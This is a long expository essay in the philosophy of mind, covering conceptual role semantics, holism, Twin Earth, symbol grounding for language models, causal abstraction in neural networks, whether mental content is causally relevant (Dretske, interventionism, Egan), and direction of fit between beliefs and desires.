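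*Talking with Tonkers* defends the minority view that any rules can determine a meaning, including Prior's rules for "tonk". On this view, if a community reasoned with "tonk", we would be wrong to translate its other sentences into the English sentences that sound the same. That seems reasonable, since a sentence that follows from every other sentence could hardly mean what its English counterpart does. But it implies that a single bad rule changes the meaning of all the other sentences in the language.

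Real minds don't collapse like this when they contain a contradiction. Harman describes the connection between premises and conclusion as a tendency that other tendencies can override, and points out that people sometimes keep believing things they know are inconsistent because they see no good way to fix the problem. This makes his account more realistic, but tendencies define a role much less precisely than a pair of rules does.

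### Which inferences count?

The rules for "and" are easy to list, but those for "tiger" are much harder. Block imagines two people, only one of whom would infer that something is dangerous from its being a tiger. Do they mean different things by "tiger", or do they just disagree about tigers? What if they disagree about whether tigers are animals?

One traditional answer uses the distinction between *analytic* sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and *synthetic* ones, which are true because of how the world is. On this view, the inference to "animal" would be part of the meaning, but the inference to "dangerous" would not. But W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled way to draw this distinction. If they are right, it is hard to justify leaving any inference out of the meaning. This leads to *holism*, the view that an element's meaning depends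 on its connections to all the others.

If every inference contributes to meaning, the consequences are strange. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, gives the example of one person who infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" and another who doesn't. The two would mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous". The sentence one accepts would then have a different meaning from the sentence the other rejects, so they wouldn't be disagreeing. The second person couldn't change their mind either, because the sentence they came to accept would not have the same meaning as the one they had rejected. Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, add that translation would be impossible and that no two people would ever share a belief.

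Holism would also imply that meanings never persist when a mind learns something new, even if it learns only that a shop now closes at six. This is a rather useless answer to the question of whether meanings persist. More modestly, tsvibt observes that what an element amounts to depends on the elements around it, which allows some changes to matter more than others.

Fodor and Lepore think that a determined role theorist could accept all this, so they offer a separate argument from *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Without this principle it would be hard to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Suppose there are 1,000 cows, of which 10 are brown, and that 9 of the brown ones are dangerous. The other cows are harmless, and so are the 990 brown things that aren't cows.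 A cow then has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and so does a brown thing, but a brown cow has a 90% chance. Someone who knows this will infer danger from "brown cow" because of what they believe about brown cows in particular and not, it seems, because of the roles of "brown" and "cow". If so, roles aren't compositional, and since meanings are, meanings can't be roles.

Block replies that the role of "cow" could include the inference to "dangerous if brown", so that the role of "brown cow" would follow from the roles of its parts. This would be far too easy as an account of how people understand phrases, and Block agrees that it would need a further psychological theory. But his reply shows that compositionality is a problem only for someone who has already ruled out counting every inference as part of a role, so the real dispute is still about holism.

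Even if Quine was wrong, relying only on analytic inferences would not help much, because there are too few of them. "Cats are grown-up kittens" and "dogs are grown-up puppies" may both be analytic, but apart from the words themselves, the two inferences have the same pattern. That pattern therefore cannot distinguish "cat" from "dog".

A person's inferences also include mistakes. Block takes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which somebody says that 57 + 65 = 5. They may have added wrongly, or they may be right because by "+" they mean a function that is just like addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers. Asking how they would correct themselves if they thought again may not settle the matter, because two people who meant different functions might make all the same corrections. We could instead idealise, as physicists do when they ignore friction in stating the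 laws of free fall, but it is unclear which of the person's answers we should ignore. This is much like the disjunction problem, where the possible mistakes involved foxes rather than sums.

Some role theorists try to avoid holism by giving certain inferences a special status without calling them analytic. Christopher Peacocke chooses the inferences that thinkers find compelling in their own right, and Paul Horwich chooses the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Block guesses that a scientific theory will replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. The two people in his example would then mean nearly the same thing by "snake", presumably close enough for them to disagree. This is the most natural reply, but comparing two people's "snake" by its connections to other concepts requires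 first knowing which of those other concepts match. It would help if some elements could be matched another way, for instance because both people are talking about the same animals.

### The same role on two planets

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the meanings of "water" and many similar words depend on what is outside the head. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a duplicate there. When someone on Earth thinks that water is greenish, the thought is about H₂O, while their duplicate's thought is about XYZ. Each element in one head has the same role as its counterpart in the other. If the two thoughts still differ in content, roles inside the head can't be all there is to content.

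Block accepts this and divides meaning into two factors. *Narrow* meaning is conceptual role, which involves nothing outside the body, so the duplicates share it. They differ in *wide* meaning, which depends on what the thought refers to. He leaves open what determines reference, so the external factor could be causal connections or, as in teleosemantics, history.

Block keeps narrow meaning because it helps to explain behaviour. Suppose a man and his duplicate each find their trousers on fire, remember that water puts out fires, and jump into a swimming pool. Their thoughts refer to different liquids, but it would be odd to give unrelated explanations of the two jumps. Similarly, two people who each think "I am in danger of being run over" will both leap aside, even though their thoughts are about different people. But if Block forgot his own name, he might think that Ned Block was in danger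 and still not move out of the road.

Harman prefers a one-factor theory. He thinks a concept's role was always supposed to include its relations to things in the world, so the concept that people on Earth use when they drink and wash in H₂O has a different role from its twin. The one-factor and two-factor theories may differ mostly in how they count the factors, and Block himself argued in 1987 that they do not differ in substance.

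Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors, inferential role and truth conditions. Could a sentence have the same role as "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that anyone who believes in both factors faces this question, whether or not they count both as parts of meaning. This is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the question. Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, repeats a related objection. If the factors always agree, one is redundant, and if they can disagree, the theory must specify which one determines reference. Pesonen would give up the demand for determinate reference and treat a mental model as representing something when it supports inferences that are good enough for some purpose. The difference between H₂O and XYZ would then matter only when it affected somebody's purposes.

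### Can symbols get their meaning from other symbols?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a case in which symbols seem to have a role but no meaning. A man who reads only English sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back sensible answers by matching shapes according to the rules. He doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand a language just by running a program, since the man does everything the computer would do.

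Defenders of conceptual role semantics usually give the *systems reply*. They say that the man corresponds to the computer's central processor, which nobody should expect to understand Chinese on its own, and that the whole system, including its memory and its machinery for reasoning, does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese even though he would then be the whole system. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, rejects Searle's conclusion and argues that a symbol's role in the complete system of symbols is enough to give it meaning.

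The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the complaint its standard name, the *symbol grounding problem*, in 1990. He compared a symbol system to a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who knew no Chinese could look things up for ever without learning what any of the words meant. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to an ability to recognise things with the senses, and building the rest from them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "striped horse". On this account, most symbols still get their meaning from their role among other symbols, but only once some symbols are connected to the world.

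Large language models are an obvious test case because they learn so much from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether the lists of numbers inside such a model can be about anything. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the one that matters here is reference. They think some models probably achieve it, especially those trained further on people's judgements of their answers. These judgements depend partly on whether the answers are true, so the training could favour internal states because they match the world. They also argue that giving a model cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

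This is a promising way around the problem that predicting the next word gives a model feedback only about text. But people can reward an answer only for seeming true to them, so the training may give a model's states the function of tracking what its judges believe. That would be another dispute like the one over the frog. A model might also borrow its reference from the people who wrote the text. Block observes that someone can pick up the name "Napoleon" from others and use it to refer to Napoleon even if most of what they believe about him is false. It is unclear whether training on people's sentences counts as picking up their words in this sense, since a person who borrows a name normally means to use it as others do.

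Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, accepts that human feedback solves part of the grounding problem. But he thinks meaning consists in conscious experience, so he denies that feedback or a body would give a machine any real understanding. This view would explain why the man in the room seems to lack something. It would also imply that unconscious states have no meaning, including those that guide a reaching arm. That is awkward, because scientists explain the arm's successes and failures by what those states represent.

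### When two systems share a role

All these arguments rely on a rather loose notion of role. It is not obvious when a brain and a computer program, say, contain elements with the same role. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a precise condition. They describe both systems as *causal models*, which are sets of variables with rules for calculating each variable's value from the values of others. A low-level model might describe individual neurons, while a high-level model describes the computation the neurons might be carrying out.

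Their example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of items, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the same relation holds within each pair. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple circuit can do this. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 otherwise.

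If all four inputs are 1, then B1 and B2 are both 1, and so is C. Suppose someone sets B2 to 0 and leaves the inputs alone. B1 is still 1, so B1 and B2 are no longer equal, and C changes to 0.

A small neural network could carry out this computation without containing anything that looks like B2. Let its inputs be *x*₁ to *x*₄. One pair of hidden units takes the values max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), which are both 0 if the inputs are equal and otherwise a 1 and a 0. Another pair does the same for *x*₃ and *x*₄. If *p* is the sum of the *x*₁–*x*₂ pair and *q* is the sum of the *x*₃–*x*₄ pair, the remaining units can calculate

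*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)),

which is 0.01 if exactly one pair of inputs differs, and 0 otherwise. To translate the network into the circuit, let B1 be 1 when the units that make up *p* are equal, let B2 be 1 when the units that make up *q* are equal, and let C be 1 when *y* is 0.

The translation has to work for interventions as well as for ordinary runs. Geiger and colleagues state the condition as

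τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)).

*L* is the low-level model, *H* is the high-level model, and *i* is an intervention on *L*. The function τ translates the values of the variables, and ω translates the intervention. So intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the circuit with it.

When all four inputs are 1, as before, all the hidden units in the network are at 0. Setting the units that make up *q* to 1 and 0, the values they would have if *x*₃ were 1 and *x*₄ were 0, makes *q* equal to 1. Since *p* is still 0, *y* is 0.01, which translates as C = 0. The matching intervention on the circuit sets B2 to 0, which also gives C = 0. When the condition holds for all the interventions that ω covers, the circuit is a *causal abstraction* of the network, and the units that make up *q* have the role of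 B2.

Geiger and colleagues apply three tests to decide whether something with this role represents anything. B2 must carry *information* about a property, the system must *use* that information in the task, and B2 must be able to *misrepresent* the property. Suppose A3 and A4 represent the expressions on two faces. B2 carries information about whether the expressions match, and the circuit needs that information to get the right answer. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B2 to 0, B2 represents the expressions as different, and the final answer will be wrong as long as B1 is correct. The corresponding units in the network would have the same content as B2.

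Errors that nobody has induced are harder to account for. Imagine a network that behaves like the circuit except that, for one pair of unequal inputs, it enters the state it normally has for equal ones. Judged against the original circuit, the network has mistaken the two inputs for each other. But it perfectly matches a slightly different circuit with an exception built in for that pair, and by that standard it made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler circuit may still give the better explanation, perhaps because it predicts more, or because some larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. If correction is what matters, the network's contents depend partly on feedback, not on role alone. If prediction is what matters, whether the network has made a mistake seems to depend partly on what is useful to the people explaining it.

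The account also assumes that inputs and outputs already have content. Geiger and colleagues say they assume this to simplify the discussion, and they set aside how those states get their contents. If A3 and A4 instead recorded whether two coins had landed heads up, B2 would represent that the coins had landed the same way. As in the Twin Earth case, the content would differ even though the circuit was unchanged. The circuit explains why B2 means "the same", but the contents of the inputs determine what is being compared.

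### How much translation is too much?

Trained networks are rarely as tidy as this one. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same-or-different task, they couldn't match the circuit's variables to separate groups of units. They found a match only after rotating the space of the units' activity, which means describing it along new axes that each mix several units. This changes the variables but not the system, just as a position on a map stays the same when it is given by its distance north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

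Some redescriptions are much more questionable. Consider a second circuit in which D1 records whether A1 and A2 are equal, D2 works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. D1 has no effect on anything. One can still define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 when they are not. These variables always have the same values as B1 and B2 in the original circuit. Setting B2 to 0 now means rewiring D2 so that it is always the opposite of D1, and C then takes the value it would take if B2 were set to 0 in the original circuit. Many people would deny that this circuit uses the original method, or that anything in it represents whether the faces match.

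Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a computation requires only a mapping between physical states and computational states, almost anything implements almost any computation. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and so does a computer running a chess program. If we pair these states in order, we could say that the stone is playing chess. If roles give states their meanings, some of the stone's states would then be about chess pieces.

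The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a chess program would also have responded differently to different moves, and that its parts affect one another in particular ways. A real implementation has to match all of this. Causal abstraction is a more exact version of this requirement, but it is not enough. According to Geiger and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Sutter and others proved that if any translation is allowed, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof requires only that the network is large enough and that its layers roughly preserve the differences between their inputs. The translations are so complicated that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them, even though the proof guarantees that they exist.

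One response is to limit which translations are allowed. Many researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations, partly because other parts of a system can easily read information in that form. This rules out many contrived cases, but it may also rule out genuine ones. Some small networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, and no linear translation separates the two. Some philosophers would instead allow only natural divisions of the system, or would use an independent theory of content to decide which states are representations. That last option would give up on explaining meaning by role alone.

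Geiger and colleagues don't build any fixed limit into their definition. They accept that an odd translation can show that a system implements an algorithm, since an experimenter can use it to control the system's answers. But they deny that every such claim explains much. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, and for this the translation has to pick out states that the system itself relies on to process new inputs.

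Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really uses the circuit's method, they should also succeed with shapes and arrows, because the arrows only need to reach A3 and A4. If they fail, B2 represented at most that two faces had the same expression, not sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite a similar result for language models. In a 2025 study, Huang and others used only linear translations and found internal variables that helped predict how a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira. A translation contrived to fit a fixed set of inputs gives no reason to expect that kind of success.

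## Does what a state means make any difference to what the mind does?

A soprano singing a plea for mercy may hit a note high enough to shatter a glass. The pitch breaks the glass, which would shatter even if her words meant something else or nothing at all. Fred Dretske gave an example like this in 1988, which *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, and asked how meaning could ever be relevant to what something does. When a person walks two streets north because they believe the shop is there, perhaps the neural activity moves their legs and its meaning makes no more difference than the meaning of the soprano's words made to the glass.

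The philosopher O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, states the problem as three claims:

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their contents.
2. The brain's intrinsic properties do not determine those contents.
3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its history or surroundings, such as its shape. The first claim is common sense. The second follows from any theory that bases content on past use, and also from the Twin Earth case, where duplicates with identical brains think about different liquids. The third fits what neuroscientists know about muscles, which contract because of the signals that reach them, not because of what happened to a person's ancestors. But the three claims seem to contradict one another.

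The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* compares content to the value of a coin. A quarter is genuine because a United States mint made it, but a vending machine responds only to features such as its size and weight, and would accept a good enough counterfeit. If content also depends on history or surroundings, it seems as irrelevant to what the mind does as the quarter's genuineness is to what the machine does.

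One response is to look for a kind of content that the brain does determine and that duplicates therefore share, such as Block's narrow meaning. Critics object that this is not really content, because someone who thinks of an apple is thinking about a fruit, not about a role inside their own head. Similarly, a "narrow value" that a quarter shared with its counterfeit would not be much like money.

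### Dretske's two kinds of cause

Dretske accepted that neural activity moves the body by its intrinsic properties, but he thought that a person's reasons explain something other than the movement. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) distinguishes the question "Why did my arm rise?" from "Why did I raise my arm?" For Dretske, the second question is about a process in which an internal state C produces a movement M, so answering it requires explaining why C produces M and not some other movement.

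A thermostat turns on a heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*, the event that sets off the process. It doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. An electrician's earlier work explains that, and it is the *structuring cause*. Dretske applied the same distinction to a duke who stands up when a queen enters the room. Her entrance triggers his standing up by making him believe that she is coming in. The structuring cause is whatever made that belief cause him to stand up rather than do something else.

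A state's content can help explain how such a link forms. A state *indicates* a condition, in Dretske's sense, if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given fixed background conditions. Suppose a rat has a state that indicates a bar in front of it. Pressing brings food only when there is a bar to press, so the food strengthens the link between this state and pressing. The state comes to produce pressing because of what it indicates. It thereby acquires the function of indicating the bar, and so represents it. Dretske identified the desire for food with the tendency of food to strengthen such links. A neural event still triggers each press, but the state's relation to the bar helps explain why that event leads to pressing.

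This is an ingenious way to keep all three claims, because content and neural activity now explain different things. The main objection is that the state seems to get its content too late to explain the behavior. The state acquires its function only by coming to produce pressing, so the function can't explain how that happened. It came to produce pressing because it indicated the bar during training, before it represented anything.

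Ludwig shows this by substituting Dretske's definition of representation into Dretske's explanation. "C produces M because C represents F" becomes "C produces M because C produces some movement because it indicated F". The supposed explanation now contains an explanation of much the same fact. Dretske could avoid this by defining representation simply as past indication, but then nearly everything would be a representation, because nearly everything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

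Commenting on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, Dretske replied that content can still be relevant to an explanation by pointing to the past indication that was the actual cause. A diploma is perhaps similar. It doesn't make a surgeon skilful, but mentioning it tells a patient about the training that did. Ludwig asks why we wouldn't just mention the past indication. One answer is that we usually know what people believe but not how their brains came to be arranged. Even so, content is then only a sign of a cause, and Dretske himself had written that we could reject "at the outset" any theory on which meaning is not causally relevant.

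Other philosophers have tried to show that content plays a causal role in the present. Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, extends Dretske's account of behaviour to mental states themselves, so that content plays a part in each individual act. *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* also defends the view that contents can be triggering causes. Anyone who holds such a view has to explain how content differs from the genuineness of a coin, which makes no difference to what the coin does.

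Ludwig also raises a problem about flexibility. Someone who believes that a friend has insulted them might return the insult, plan an elaborate revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If training linked the belief to one movement, that link doesn't explain why the same belief produces a quite different movement next week. Dretske could reply that training gives a state a general role in combination with other states. Ludwig doubts that rewards could do this, because a reward affects the brain as a local stimulus, whatever distant fact the state indicates. Shea is more optimistic. He suggests that when a rat works out a route through a maze and finds food, the food reinforces the whole system of computation and behaviour, not just one movement. This would help explain how the rat chooses routes, but explaining how a person plans revenge would take much more.

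### What makes a difference?

The philosopher James Woodward, with Christopher Hitchcock, developed *interventionism*, which gives a simpler test for causation. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Rescorla (2018) holds in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* that psychologists explain behaviour by saying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed a psychological state. Raatikainen (2006) holds in *Mental Causation, Interventions, and Contrasts* that interventionism makes mental causation much less of a problem than it had seemed.

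The test gives the right result for the soprano. The glass would still break if she sang a different word at the same pitch, but probably not if she sang the same word an octave lower. The walker's belief also counts as a cause under the test, because the walker would turn south if the belief were changed to represent the shop as two streets south.

But changing the belief in this way also changes its vehicle. To test content separately, we would have to change the content and leave the vehicle alone, as we can change the soprano's word without changing her pitch. Shea's wheeled device rolls to a charger at the 10-metre mark. Suppose an identical device came together by accident, with the same settings but no history of charging. On Shea's theory, its registers would have no content yet, but it would roll to the same place. By this test, content that depends on history makes no difference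 to the rolling.

An interventionist can reply that the result depends on which alternatives we compare. Many slightly different neural patterns could represent the shop as two streets north, and all of them would have sent the walker north. The exact pattern is therefore mostly irrelevant to why the walker went north and not south. Similarly, when someone hails a cab, neural details explain exactly how the arm went up, but a belief may explain why the movement counted as hailing. This is a good reason to explain behaviour by beliefs, but it does not show that their content makes the difference, because the neural patterns also share a causal role inside the head, and that role might be enough to explain the behaviour.

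### Resemblance and surroundings

O'Brien thinks that Dretske misidentified what makes a thermostat work. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. Suppose it bends by 2 mm at 20°C, 4 mm at 15°C and 6 mm at 10°C. The temperature causes the bending, and the amount of bending also matches the temperature in an orderly way. O'Brien argues that this match, rather than the causation, explains the thermostat's ability to control the heater. A strip that cooled with the room but kept its shape would be useless, while one whose shape matched the temperature without being caused by it would work perfectly well.

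The relations among the strip's shapes mirror the relations among the temperatures, even though the strip and the temperatures share no properties. O'Brien calls this *second-order resemblance*. Such resemblances are very common. The same three shapes also match any other evenly spaced series, such as the heights of three stairs. O'Brien therefore adds that a system's dispositions to behave determine what kind of thing its states represent. Because the strip controls a heater, its shapes represent room temperatures, and the resemblance then determines that a 4 mm bend represents 15°C.

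Anne-Kathrin Koch objected that if dispositions to behave can determine content, resemblance is unnecessary. Worse, she argued, content that comes from those dispositions can't also produce them. In *Rehabilitating Resemblance Redux*, O'Brien replies by comparing mental vehicles to the *Mona Lisa*. The painting represents a woman only because it makes viewers think of one, but it does that partly because it looks like a woman. In the same way, he argues, resemblance explains how a vehicle gives a system its dispositions.

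This reply is reasonable, but it may not show that content helps close the switch. Suppose the metal ages and the strip starts to bend by 6 mm at 15°C. A 6 mm bend would still turn on the heater, but too early. The resemblance explains why a working thermostat succeeds in heating the room when it is cold, but the bend alone explains why the circuit closes. O'Brien also acknowledges that he has worked out his solution for only one very simple device and that it may not extend to human minds.

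A more radical response denies that the causes of behaviour are all in the head. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, imagines Theo, who sets out from Missouri to see the Pacific, and his duplicate on Twin Earth, who sets out for the ocean called "the Pacific" there. Their brains are alike when they leave, but Theo's Route 66 goes through New Mexico to California, whereas his duplicate's turns up into Colorado. The two men soon make different turns, and Lalor concludes that their behaviour can be predicted from their intentions but not from their neural properties.

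The example doesn't quite support this. The men turn differently because their roads differ, and anyone who knew the roads could predict the turns from the brain state the men share. Lalor has a better argument in the same paper. Theo might use a map, ask a pedestrian or steer by the sun, and if he takes the wrong exit, he will find out from a road sign. Someone who knows he intends to reach the Pacific can predict that he will get there without predicting his turns. Neuroscientists classify brain states without reference to oceans, so their classification alone wouldn't support this prediction. In *Content for psychology*, Carruthers defends the opposite view, that psychology needs only narrow content, though he allows that content involving the surroundings is fine for some everyday purposes.

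Some philosophers also describe behaviour by its surroundings. On their view, a thirsty woman reaching for a glass is trying to get water, not merely extending her arm, and a belief about water seems well suited to explain that. But if her movement counts as trying to get water only because a belief about water caused it, the explanation can hardly fail.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan denies that content plays this role. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she summarises her 2025 book, which argues that the vehicles (the physical states that carry content) are real but that their content is not essential to them. One of her examples is reaching. Suppose a hand is at position (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 3). Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives (3, 2), the movement the hand has to make. A scientist can map the activity of groups of neurons onto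 these numbers and show that the brain carries out the subtraction.

For Egan, the scientist's theory includes the calculation, the neural structures that carry it out, and facts about the normal environment, such as that certain activity correlates with where the cup is. Together these explain why the hand reaches the cup. Saying that the activity *represents* the cup's position adds a *gloss*, an informal description that suits the scientist's purposes. The gloss lets the scientist call some reaches accurate and others mistaken, and it connects the calculation to the question of how people know where things are, which the scientist set out to answer. For the frog, a scientist may choose "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether they are interested in the frog's place in its environment, its survival or its prey-catching mechanism.

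Egan's view would remove the original problem, because the first of the three claims would be false as a claim about causes. Shea answers that the facts narrow down the content without depending on anyone's interests. In his example, a cell in a rat's brain fires at a certain place in a maze, and the firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there. The rat's route led to food because of where the rat was, not because of the dot. Likewise, flies were never nourishing because they were black. Shea adds that correlations may explain how an animal reliably brings about an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success.

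If Shea is right, there are objective facts about what the rat's cell represents. It is less clear that these facts add anything to an explanation of the rat's success, because someone who knew all the correlations and the whole history of feedback could presumably explain it without mentioning what the cell represents.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, makes two other objections. A toad's neurons may represent something even if we can't say exactly what. And when we say that somebody believes it is raining, we pick out whatever makes them take an umbrella, not whatever makes them laugh uncontrollably. Egan compares describing beliefs to measuring temperature, where the numbers belong to the scale and not to the object. Orlandi replies that we can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but not between ascribing a belief in rain and ascribing a belief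 in sunshine. A realist can explain this by saying that the person's state represents rain.

Scientists may also need content to find the vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe how researchers look for activity that correlates with something, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. They then revise their ideas about both the activity and what it represents. They might start with one cell's firing rate and end up with a pattern across a population of cells. Mace and Roskies think it is artificial to leave content out of the theory when it helps so much to identify the vehicles. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the stimulus feature helps to determine content but isn't itself content, and that a provisional description can guide a discovery without becoming part of the finished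 theory. That seems right about finished theories, but neuroscience has very few of them.

### What an observer can predict

Someone who knew all of a person's wiring, its current state and everything that would reach their senses could in principle predict their movements without mentioning content. Nobody knows anything close to this about a human being. The wiring alone wouldn't be enough to predict where Theo ends up, since that also depends on the roads.

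A single content is even less use on its own, as the example of the insulted friend shows. But we can combine it with the person's other beliefs and desires to predict an outcome that they might reach in many ways. This is compatible with Egan's view, because a gloss can be useful for prediction. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, she adds that everyday talk of beliefs and desires shapes people's behaviour to fit standards of rationality, which makes them more predictable. This presumably helps much less with predicting what rats do.

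When something breaks, an observer can predict a device's behavior better from its wiring than from what its states represent. Suppose the wheeled device's position register reads too high. An observer who knows only that the register represents position will wrongly expect the device to stop at the charger, while one who has traced the fault won't. But if the device then tries new targets until it charges, an observer who knows that its task is to reach the charger can predict that it will eventually get there, without knowing about the fault or which target will work.

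## What makes a mental element steer behaviour instead of only describing the world?

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the two lists match word for word and both say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, while the detective's is in what he wrote. The detective corrects the mismatch by altering his list, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the shopper has to go back for the butter.

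Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world has to change to fit it. (This is unrelated to the direction of a mind's effects, which is the kind of difference the mind makes.) Which kind of list it is depends on how somebody uses it, since both lists have the same contents.

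Shea's wheeled device is a very simple example, with a position register that describes where it is and a target register that steers it. If someone pushes the device away from its charger, the position register changes to match the new location, while the target register stays the same and the device rolls back.

In 1994, the philosopher Michael Smith proposed defining beliefs and desires by how they respond to a perception with the content that *p* is false. A belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to remain and to dispose the person to make *p* true. For example, someone who sees shutters on the ice cream shop will usually stop believing that it is open, but they may still want it to be open and knock to get someone to open it.

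Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, object that a perception that contradicts a belief tends to end it only if the person trusts the perception. On a hot day, a dry road often seems to have puddles on it, but an experienced driver who sees them has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith can't solve this by requiring that the driver take the perception to be accurate, because that would mean believing what it shows, and a definition of belief can't rely on belief. Some desires also behave as beliefs are supposed to. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are doing well. Her desire that they win is a real desire, but it disappears when she sees them losing.

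Another option is to say that beliefs *ought* to fit the world, whether or not they do. Sobel and Copp reply that some prior difference between beliefs and desires must explain why different standards apply to them. They conclude that direction of fit may be only a metaphor. They leave open that beliefs and desires could be defined by what they do, but they expect a successful definition to use many differences in role. It might also define the two together, so that mentioning one in the account of the other would no longer be a fault.

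### Signals that describe and direct

Some signals seem to fall on both sides of Anscombe's distinction. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, names them after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. On her account, a representation is *directive* if its function is to guide whatever uses it to bring about what it represents. It can have this function even if it usually fails, as many desires do. A representation is *descriptive* if its users can do their jobs in the normal way only when what it represents is the case. For example, a belief that an umbrella is in the hall cupboard helps keep someone dry only if the umbrella is there.

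When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it means something like "come here and eat". It can do this only if there is food, so it also means "there is food here". The call makes the chicks run to the hen, presumably without their first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat and working out what to do.

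Millikan argues that such signals are more primitive than beliefs or desires. An animal has to combine pure descriptions with pure goals to benefit from either, which requires some ability to draw inferences. She suspects that human intentions are still of the more primitive kind. An intention to see the dentist on Tuesday leads someone to go, and they also treat the visit as a fact about Tuesday when a friend suggests lunch.

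Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that this idea doesn't fit well with the rest of Millikan's theory. Together they would imply that every representation both describes and directs, which would undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the category. That may be a problem for her theory of content, but it doesn't remove the contrast between the chick and the shopper, because whether an inference comes between a signal and an action depends on how the animal works, not on a theory of content.

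A state can also produce behaviour without representing anything to be done. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but it would be odd to say that the neuron tells the muscle to contract. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) calls such states triggers. For Ward, a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it could bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Fine changes in the state must also make fine changes to the outcome. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex may produce a grasp with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on the object. A bee's dance can send other bees to the same flowers in different winds, which require them to fly differently. The motor neuron does not meet the first condition because it has only one way to make the muscle contract.

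This distinction is helpful, but it depends on how finely one counts behaviours. If a heart beating at 80 beats per minute is doing something different from a heart beating at 90, then hearts have several ways to move blood. Ward considers defining a different behaviour by the purpose of the explanation or by the part of the system that uses the state, and acknowledges that both replies have difficulties.

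### What makes a state a desire?

Desires are the most familiar states that steer behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make some. She will also find the thought of tea pleasant, keep thinking about it and feel that having some would be a good idea. Most theories define desire by one of these effects, or by something that underlies them, and treat the rest as side effects.

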